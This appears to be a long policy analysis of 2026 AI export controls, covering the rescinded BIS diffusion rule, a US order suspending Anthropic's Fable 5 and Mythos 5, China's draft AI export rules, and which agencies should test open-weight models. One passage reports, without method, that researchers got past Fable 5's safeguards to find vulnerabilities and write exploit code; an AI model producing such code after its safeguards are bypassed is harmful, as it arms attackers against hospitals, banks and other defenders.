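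The idea was sound, but BIS chose a poor measure of ability, the number of operations used in training. DeepSeek released R1 five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. Its base model had used about a thirtieth of the threshold, so R1 would not have raised the threshold no matter how many closed models it matched. The rule would also have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, because they used fewer than 10^26 operations. Ability tests would have handled both cases better, though they are slower than counting operations and easier to dispute.

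The rule's chip controls had a related weakness. One exception, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), let a customer in most countries receive a limited amount of processing power each year without a licence. BIS had designed the exception to limit who could train a frontier model, but open weights make it equally important who can run one. The annual limit is equivalent to roughly 1,700 H200 chips, which is few for frontier training but enough to run about 70 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

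The rule never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* noted that BIS had not yet published the formal notice, so the text was still in the regulations. More than a year later, Mayer Brown still described a policy of non-enforcement, while Harvard Law Review wrote that BIS had rescinded the rule. Either way, BIS had no working category for closed weights when it next wanted to control a model.

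### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cyber defenders. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order to suspend access by all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

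The government issued the order in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

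Commerce Secretary Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that certain exports now require a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in every country.

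The letter cited two legal grounds: the power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for applying that concern worldwide.

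It is harder to say whether using a hosted model is an export at all. Under the regulations, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer and never sees the weights. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from this kind of export, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it.

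According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, Commerce will probably reply that foreign labs can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so giving them access to the model amounts to releasing it. The essay argues that if sharing object code doesn't count as a release just because someone could reconstruct the source code, then offering access to a hosted model shouldn't count as one just because someone could distill it. That seems right under the existing rules. Congress could change them, and the pending bill on remote access suggests that some members think BIS currently lacks the power to regulate such access.

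On 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office asked the Commerce Department which criteria it would use to restore access, who would decide, and whether other developers would receive similar letters (*Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

Commerce eased the order before the courts had settled the question. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5, having determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

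The strongest argument against the order was foreign availability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack. A foreigner who wanted to repeat what Fable 5 had done could therefore have used a Chinese model.

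Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the Amazon report could check it. The result shows only that this bypass gave users nothing new. Foreigners may still have been unable to find an equivalent of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. If the bypass had unlocked all of those abilities, the order would have had a real purpose.

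A monitoring agency that kept the leading open-weight models ready to run could have repeated the Amazon prompts on them within a day or so. Lutnick would then have known before signing whether the order would withhold anything those models didn't already provide. Commerce seems to see CAISI in this role. When members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models, according to S&P Global. But it is unclear how much testing preceded the letter. Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that CAISI later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

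The order also had drawbacks abroad. Four days after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which no American order could switch off. Saif Khan, a former US official, predicted in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models "at least on the margin". His prediction is sensible, because a company in Canada or Japan had just learned that it could lose an American model overnight because of its employees' nationality.

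### Where controls can work

Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that nobody can control an AI model, because it is a file that people can send in seconds. He accepts that controls on chipmaking equipment have slowed China, since the equipment is physical. Cody draws this lesson from the 1990s, when the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and investigated Phil Zimmermann, whose email encryption program had spread abroad. By 1996 the government had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department’s milder rules, because it could not contain published mathematics.

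The comparison works for Kimi K3 but not for Fable 5, because Anthropic had not published Fable 5's weights and cut off every user on the day the order arrived. The government was able to enforce the order, but it failed because it was far too broad and withheld little of value. Because controls on hosted models can be highly effective, a badly aimed one does a lot of damage.

This distinction fits Khawam's argument in Lawfare, a national-security law site, that export controls can reduce the risks after publication only at the right chokepoints. These are places where someone still has to go through a company that the government can regulate, such as when buying advanced chips or renting a large number of them from a cloud provider. Downloading a file is not a chokepoint, because once thousands of people have copies, users don't depend on any single company to get the model.

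For each release, a monitoring agency can therefore ask what a user still needs after downloading the weights. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro requires at least three expensive servers, while running a model that fits on a laptop may require nothing that an export official can withhold.

Other writers doubt that controls can achieve much even at chokepoints. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. Khawam could accept this, since a control may delay a dangerous use without deciding which country is ahead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) goes further and argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. It also argues that the companies that provide access to models are better placed to deal with misuse. That may be true for hosted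 models, such as the one the South Korean bank attacker apparently reached through a reseller, but these companies can't see what happens on a criminal's own machines.

Another objection, made in a Lawfare article, is that the Entity List, sanctions and prosecutions restrict the inputs to Chinese AI development but can't change the rewards for its outputs. While Washington debated penalties, Beijing's city government was offering companies vouchers for computing power. Chip controls may even encourage open releases. Webster notes that Chinese start-ups with few chips struggle to serve users while also training their next model. Publishing the weights helps because users can then run the model on their own computers.

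When an agency finds a strong new Chinese open-weight model, tightening chip controls might make the next one weaker but also give its developer another reason to publish it, so the controls won't necessarily lead to fewer such models. Officials need to decide which effect matters more to them. A weaker Chinese model is a success if they mainly want to preserve the American lead, but more open releases could be the larger problem if they mainly worry about criminals everywhere.

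### China's draft controls

China has begun to consider limits on its own models. In July 2026, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in three leading developers, Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss limiting foreigners' use of their strongest models. CNAS (2026) adds that the options included barring public release. By August, a policy was emerging, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Companies would release basic models freely, officials would review frontier models for security, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

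On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

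Beijing's reasoning resembles Washington's. Both governments regard their best models as security assets, and both exempt technology that is already public. China's draft also follows four years of American chip controls, and it is hard to defend those controls while objecting to the draft in principle. Cheung and Wang think Beijing has supported open weights partly because they offset a shortage of computing power and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. If that shortage eased, Beijing would have less reason to let companies release their best models openly.

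China and the United States treat hosted models differently. China's draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Commerce's June order, by contrast, cut off foreigners who used a model on Anthropic's own service. China's approach would let companies keep selling to foreign customers while holding the weights themselves, so they could monitor use and withdraw access. It would also make other countries more dependent on Chinese companies than open weights do.

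The effect of simplified licensing depends on how the ministry handles applications. The exemption covers models that are already public, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but not a company's next model before its release. If the ministry approves every application automatically, as Brand and Lambert expect, little will change. If approval takes six weeks, defenders in every country, including the United States, will have six more weeks to prepare. If the ministry sometimes refuses, foreigners may never get access to China's best weights.

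CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published that October, describes the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models and discusses what it means for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to run AI on its own terms. Governments that have built services on Chinese weights would keep the models they have already downloaded, but they could fall a generation or two behind and have to choose between renting a newer Chinese model and an American one.

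Jamison (2026), in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, sees an opportunity for the United States to spread its own models while China holds back. But a Chinese retreat would also strengthen the case for some American controls. If no comparable model were available from abroad, restricting a dangerous closed model would again keep its abilities from foreign users. Officials who loosen a control because of a Chinese release should therefore loosen it only up to the level of ability that release made public, rather than assume China will keep publishing.

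Export officials also need to know why a gap narrowed and whether a restriction would affect the cause. Several findings do not justify a new control.

| Finding | Reasonable export response |
|---|---|
| A foreign open-weight model matches a controlled American model in the ability that justified the control, and restricted buyers can run it | Lift the control for models at or below that level |
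| The foreign model matches on average but is well behind in that ability | Keep the control and test the next release |
| A closed American model has a dangerous ability that no downloadable model has | Require licences to send its weights abroad; limit hosted access only for specific users or countries, and only with clear legal authority |
| A bypass of a closed model's safeguards gives users nothing that open-weight models don't already offer | Ask the developer to fix it, without an export order |
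| A Chinese developer trained its model on restricted American chips | Act against the suppliers and intermediaries |
| A Chinese developer trained its model on rented chips abroad | Ask Congress for authority over remote access |
| A Chinese developer distilled a closed American model on a large scale | Consider listing the company; its published weights will stay available |
| A Chinese model improved mainly through the developer's own research | No new control; warn defenders |
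| A powerful open-weight model runs on far fewer chips than earlier ones | Review the size of chip shipments that need no licence |
| Chinese companies stop publishing their best models | Don't assume they have slowed down; reassess foreign availability for each new closed American model |

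## Effects on open-source developers at home

The foreign-availability test compares a foreign model with an American one, so an agency that applies it has to test American models too. Defenders also need warnings about both foreign and American models. If an American company had been the first to publish a model as good at building attacks as GLM-5.3, hospitals and banks would have been in the same danger.

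A worrying CAISI assessment won't stop a Chinese company like Z.ai from releasing models, but an American company with the same result could lose government customers, face questions in Congress or receive a letter from the Commerce Secretary. It might then stop publishing weights, which would leave Chinese models with less competition.

One bill in Congress would avoid this problem by examining mainly foreign models. According to the office of Rep. Gabe Evans (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026), the Commerce Department would assess the risks of leading models from foreign adversaries, including whether they could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The department would also compare those models with American open ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance. By this description, an American model with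 GLM-5.3's hacking abilities would appear in the department's report only as an alternative to GLM-5.3, which would be convenient for the American developer but wouldn't help defenders.

### Testing both halves of the dilemma

China can use any strong open-weight model that an American company publishes, but if no American company publishes one, American businesses that want open weights use Chinese models.

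In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and help with operational decisions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta could not enforce that ban in a Chinese military laboratory. Reuters did not establish whether the armed forces ever used the tool.

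ChatBIT shows that a licence won't keep published weights away from a rival's military. It is only weak evidence that Llama strengthened that military, because Chinese companies had published models of similar size by the time the researchers described ChatBIT in June 2024. Llama probably did more for China by giving many of its commercial labs a starting point.

As in the earlier three-country example, a release raises a country's level only if it beats what people there can already use. By December 2026, an American release could therefore raise China's level of general ability only if it scored above Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 on the Artificial Analysis index. The best closed American model scored 368, so the first half of the dilemma applied only to American releases between those two scores. Amazon's Ergo was below that range. The range is wider for some dangerous skills. By Z.ai's figures,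 Anthropic's Mythos 5 was well ahead of GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws, so publishing Mythos 5's weights would have made attackers everywhere much more capable.

More recent evidence supports the second half. A press report carried by Slashdot, a technology news site, named the heads of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy among executives who publicly promote Chinese models as a way to cut costs. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. OpenRouter's customers are probably more likely than most to compare prices, but the companies in the House inquiry also gave price as a main reason for choosing Chinese models.

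An American release would not necessarily win these customers back. OpenAI's gpt-oss attracted far more downloads than the stronger Kimi K2 Thinking, but probably because it ran on ordinary machines. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, an October 2026 brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that any company with servers can offer a published model, and that competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. By this reasoning, Chinese models are cheap largely because they are open. A comparable American model could become cheap in the same way if it needed no more hardware.

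The USCC suggests that wide use of open models, especially in factories and robots, could also give China real-world data that American developers would find hard to match. This is plausible for models that Chinese companies deploy themselves. It is less plausible for a company like Airbnb, which runs Qwen on servers in the United States and does not need to send its data to Alibaba.

For most American releases, then, the second half of the dilemma matters more. The exception is a model well ahead of every downloadable alternative in a dangerous skill, and officials can identify one only by testing both American and foreign models.

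### How monitoring could burden developers

Reporting duties suit closed models better than open ones, even though they seem to be the lightest burden. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill drafted in June, would require the developers of certain models to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. The developer of a closed model can search its own logs for incidents, while a developer that has published its weights often learns of misuse from the news. The latter could easily report the incidents it knows about, but it could not meet a duty to find every incident.

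Testing before release takes time. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models allows the government up to 30 days. In the summer of 2026, GLM-5.2 was the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks for about 41 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3, which led for about 32 days until GLM-5.3. A 30-day review could take up most of an American model's time as the leader, while its Chinese competitors would not have to wait. Developers can recover some of this time by running their own final checks during the review. Z.ai itself held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks for testing.

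The review could also disrupt a small company's work. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log in detail who used it and limit their own employees' access. OpenAI can presumably manage that, but a start-up with 30 employees might have no such environment, and most of its staff might be working on that one model.

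Liability is harder to estimate. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. If it covered open weights, courts would have to decide what developers should have done about users who remove the safeguards. Until they did, a cautious lawyer might advise against publishing. The draft would also override state AI laws, which could save small developers the cost of complying with differing state rules.

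A bill introduced in the House in July would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Nobody can shut down a model that thousands of people have copied, so a government that wanted a reliable off switch would have to stop the developer from publishing the model.

None of these proposals had become law by the end of September. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills and that leading executives had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September.

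### Have developers held back?

A chilling effect occurs when people give up something lawful because they fear the consequences. The clearest signs of one in 2026 involve closed models. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its latest models while the administration finished the testing framework. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a manager at the security company Black Duck who, after the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, spoke of a lasting "chilling effect" on the use of such models. This was one person's impression, and it concerned customers rather than developers.

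Developers of open models mainly faced uncertainty. On 4 August, the White House showed selected companies a framework that covered only closed models and stated that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. The same day, officials told industry representatives that they were considering adding open models, Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). By 13 August, the White House was reportedly preparing to include open models that reached the frontier (PYMNTS, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the Risk File*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so a company that had not attended the meetings could not check whether the rules applied to its model.

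Being exempt can also hurt a developer. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, Nolan (2026) found that some makers of open models feared customers would prefer closed ones that looked "government-approved". The fear is reasonable because banks and hospitals often have to justify their choice of supplier, but Nolan doesn't report any lost sales.

American companies kept publishing weights throughout this period. Thinking Machines, a start-up, released an open-weight model in July, and Amazon released Ergo in December. Meta released Muse Glimmer in August and had published Muse Spark Open by October. No American developer appears to have announced that it cancelled an open release because of government testing.

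This is reassuring but doesn't prove that monitoring is harmless. Companies rarely announce models they decided not to publish. The framework also exempted open models at first, so their developers had not yet gone through the review that might deter them. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that publishing assessments of Chinese models did not stop American companies from releasing their own.

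Commercial reasons seem to explain the shortage of American open models better than regulation does. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that some open-weight labs struggle to raise money because investors see less profit in a product anyone can download. The Manhattan Institute brief adds that leading companies keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

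### Free speech

A government that goes beyond testing and tries to restrict publication has to contend with the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code, the version of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

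Model weights are a harder case than source code. Nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers, and a training program sets them automatically. But researchers publish weights so that others can study a model and check their claims about it, as they do with scientific data. A court could decide either way, and it might treat a research group that publishes a small model differently from a company that publishes a commercial product.

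If weights count as speech, a rule requiring permission before publication would be a prior restraint, the kind of restriction American courts distrust most. Under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a government that licenses films must prove that a film is unprotected, act quickly, and get a prompt decision from a court. A licensing system for weights would be easier to defend if it met the same conditions, and much more vulnerable if it relied on secret criteria and had no deadline.

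Even a national security ban on publishing an American model could collapse if a Chinese company published an equivalent. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

Americans also have a right to receive information from abroad. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda unless the addressee asked for it. A ban on downloading Chinese weights would probably face a similar challenge. The government could cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. But that decision relied heavily on the risk that China would collect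 Americans' data, and a model running on a company's own servers doesn't have to send data anywhere.

Testing published weights restricts nobody's speech, since CAISI only downloads files that anyone may download. But officials could restrict speech if they used the results to pressure websites that host the models. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of objectionable titles and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court ruled this unconstitutional. CAISI can publish a list of dangerous models, but if an official sent the list to Hugging Face and hinted at consequences for hosting them, that could be unconstitutional for the same reason.

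### Competing answers

Many American politicians and companies want to build domestic alternatives. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models, called for better access to computing for start-ups and academics, and left developers to decide whether to publish. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the country needed more open-source AI to compete with China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). The House Homeland Security Committee made "Build the American Alternative" the first group of recommendations in its joint report. The two chairmen asked the administration to give open-weight developers access to federal computers and to direct agencies to use their models.

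Evans's bill has the same aim but a smaller budget. Its sponsor describes duties to identify barriers, coordinate with companies and publish comparisons, but doesn't mention funding. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* dates the bill's introduction to 27 August 2026. A House subcommittee passed it five days later, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't enact it before the session ends in early January.

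*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, dismissed the bill as a sign of anxiety about China's progress and accused Washington of turning technology into a geopolitical battleground. The newspaper has an obvious interest in Chinese models, but its headline is fair. Developers choose a model because it is good, cheap and well supported, and a government can pay for computers more easily than it can create a community of users. Computing subsidies also do nothing about dangerous American releases and could lead to one.

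The Manhattan Institute brief proposes a trade with closed-model companies, which want antitrust protection so they can cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. In return for this "safe harbor", they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. The protection would cover cooperation between competitors, not harm caused by the models.

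The schedule could ease the dilemma with the right delay. Based on UK AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber skills, American models published about six months after their debut would be roughly level with what Chinese companies had already released. China would therefore gain little, while American businesses would get a domestic option. However, a company may decline the trade because it values its secrets more than the antitrust protection. Small open-weight labs have less need to coordinate with rivals, so they would benefit little from the trade and would face more competition.

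Hedlin wants the United States to concentrate on making open models safer, by removing dangerous abilities and developing safeguards that users can't easily strip out. Under Hedlin's main proposal, the government would set performance and safety standards in advance and promise tens of billions of dollars in total to developers who met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no ownership. Federal agencies that need customised models would also favour secure American open ones, and closed-model companies could sell smaller labs the right to distil their models.

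A criminal can ignore a safer American model and download a less safe Chinese one. The new safeguards would also have to be far more durable than GLM-5.3's, which users can remove cheaply. Hedlin's answer is to share the methods with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin also argues that China is more likely to accept common rules if the United States has frontier open models that the rules would bind, since otherwise the proposal would look like an excuse to hold back Chinese companies. This approach is sensible, but it depends on an agreement that doesn't yet exist.

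Some people would limit the most dangerous releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that powerful open models are harder to control because nobody can revoke or update the weights (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). But Anthropic says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The Senate negotiators' proposed power to block unsafe models is closer to a limit, though it is unclear whether it would cover open weights.

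The industry letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is the main reply. Its signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so they had little to lose by signing. OpenAI and Google signed later, as did DoorDash, one of the companies in the House inquiry, and CrowdStrike, which investigated the South Korean bank breaches.

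The reply is convincing against a general ban but weaker against a temporary limit on the first model of its kind. A rule against publishing American weights with Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks would have given defenders time to prepare between that model's announcement in April 2026 and the release of GLM-5.3 in late August. After that, the rule would have restrained Americans while attackers used GLM-5.3. Any such limit should therefore name a specific ability and expire when a downloadable foreign model has it. Officials would learn when that had happened by monitoring foreign releases, so monitoring could help American developers as well as threaten them.

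### Keeping the burden low

The simplest way to protect developers is to test only weights that are already public. Developers then don't have to file anything, delay a release or reveal trade secrets, and the agency can ignore most small projects. But the agency can't warn defenders before attackers get the model, or let the developer fix a problem before release. If testing took 22 days, as it did for GLM-5.2, attackers would have a three-week head start.

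Voluntary early access can recover that time. If an American developer gave CAISI access to its model 22 days before release, an assessment could be ready on release day. However, the developers who decline may be those whose models most need testing, and a voluntary scheme can become compulsory in practice. Ramkumar reports that industry executives thought it risky to bypass the White House review, particularly if safety concerns came up later. To keep the scheme voluntary, the agency would have to keep refusals confidential, and other departments could not make contracts depend on participation. The government would then have little influence over a reluctant company.

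Using one standard for domestic and foreign models means giving Ergo the same tests as Kimi K3.1 Pro and publishing the results in the same form. This would make CAISI's findings more credible in Beijing and in countries choosing between the two. It would add little work. If a fifth of the 120 notable releases in the earlier invented example were American, they would account for about 3 of the 14 full evaluations each year. The drawback is political, since a US agency would sometimes have to announce that an American model was the most dangerous one available, and officials who want to promote American models would not welcome that.

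Published methods let a developer estimate its own result before release and let outsiders check the agency's work. Under the White House framework, by contrast, Nolan reports that the benchmarking process may be classified and that the NSA's director decides which models it covers. Some secrecy is justified because developers can train models on known tests and attackers can learn from realistic hacking tasks. An agency could publish its thresholds, computing limits, scoring rules and a few sample tasks while keeping the rest private. Some developers would still tune their models to the samples, and outsiders would have to take part of each result on trust.

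Separating testers from regulators would make developers more willing to cooperate. CAISI has no power to ban a model, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A company that lends CAISI an unreleased model may reasonably wonder who else will see the results. Nolan reports that Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, has argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency". A written rule could stop testers from passing on a developer's confidential results unless they find an urgent danger. Regulators would then act more slowly and with less information, and a developer whose model might be judged an urgent danger would still have some reason not to share it.

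## Who should do the monitoring and how to judge it

A rule that keeps testers' results from regulators is hard to enforce when both groups work for the same secretary, as they do at the Commerce Department. The government could instead give the testing to an intelligence agency or a White House office, share it with allied institutes, or rely on private trackers. It tried parts of several of these arrangements in 2026.

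### A civilian testing centre

CAISI has good access to models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that it had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes its technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI.

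The centre is short of money. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, and Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million, including half of a two-year federal loan. UK AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

CAISI also has no statute that sets out its duties. In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill to provide one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year and cap the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient but withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Congress has to appropriate the money separately, so the centre could receive less than the authorised amount.

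CAISI's biggest weakness is its lack of independence. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. Between those two departures, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

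During the pause, CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July and of GLM-5.3 in September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) therefore went too far in saying that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". However, every model assessment on NIST's list since June concerns a Chinese model, and the list has no entry for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model at the end of the year.

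On 13 August, Rep. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick asking him to explain the leadership changes and the block on reports (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna also asked how the department would measure the risks of Chinese models without a permanent director at CAISI. He objected that CAISI no longer published results on censorship and Communist Party talking points, although President Trump had told it to study them in his AI Action Plan.

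A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a secretary could still delay or withhold a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to require publication within a fixed number of days and a written reason for anything withheld.

### An intelligence agency

The June executive order directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of advanced models' cyber abilities. It also lets the NSA's director decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

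The NSA can compare a model's skills with what foreign hackers are doing, and it may learn about unpublished Chinese models. *Red Lines* argues that nobody can responsibly test abilities such as military planning or biological weapons design in the open. It proposes that the Energy Department's national laboratories do this testing on their own computers, because a commercial cloud provider could log sensitive queries.

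But a hospital or a foreign bank can't act on a classified warning. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. It could benefit from keeping quiet about a weakness that a new model can exploit, and outsiders couldn't check whether it was doing so.

*Red Lines* would partly solve this by having the laboratories write summaries fit for publication. In a June letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). It is sensible to divide the work this way, with the NSA contributing intelligence and running the secret tests, and a civilian body issuing the warnings.

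### A White House office

The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

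CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the June export order took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. Transformer found that this work had little influence on the outcome, which presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders fought over. Testers who worked closer to the president might have had more say, and some people think moving the centre there could also bring it more money.

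But a White House office would find it difficult to publish a result that embarrassed the president, and its priorities can change quickly. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described how departures were changing who led AI policy. By mid-October, Trump had put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating it. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argued that contradictory impulses and susceptibility to outside interests had already damaged trust in the administration's oversight. The White House makes many of the decisions, so it needs the results early, but it doesn't need to employ the testers.

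### Allied institutes

The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, published a week after the model's launch, is the best argument for sharing the work. A government that doubts American motives has less reason to dismiss a result that British testers also signed. An ally can also keep publishing when the United States stops. UK AISI published its own comparison of open and closed models in July, the month after the reported pause at CAISI.

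UK AISI has close ties to the rest of the British government without being part of an intelligence agency or the prime minister's office. According to Transformer, it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Those ties give it influence but make it less independent than a university would be. UK AISI's publications covered only American models until 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, so it has little published experience with Chinese ones.

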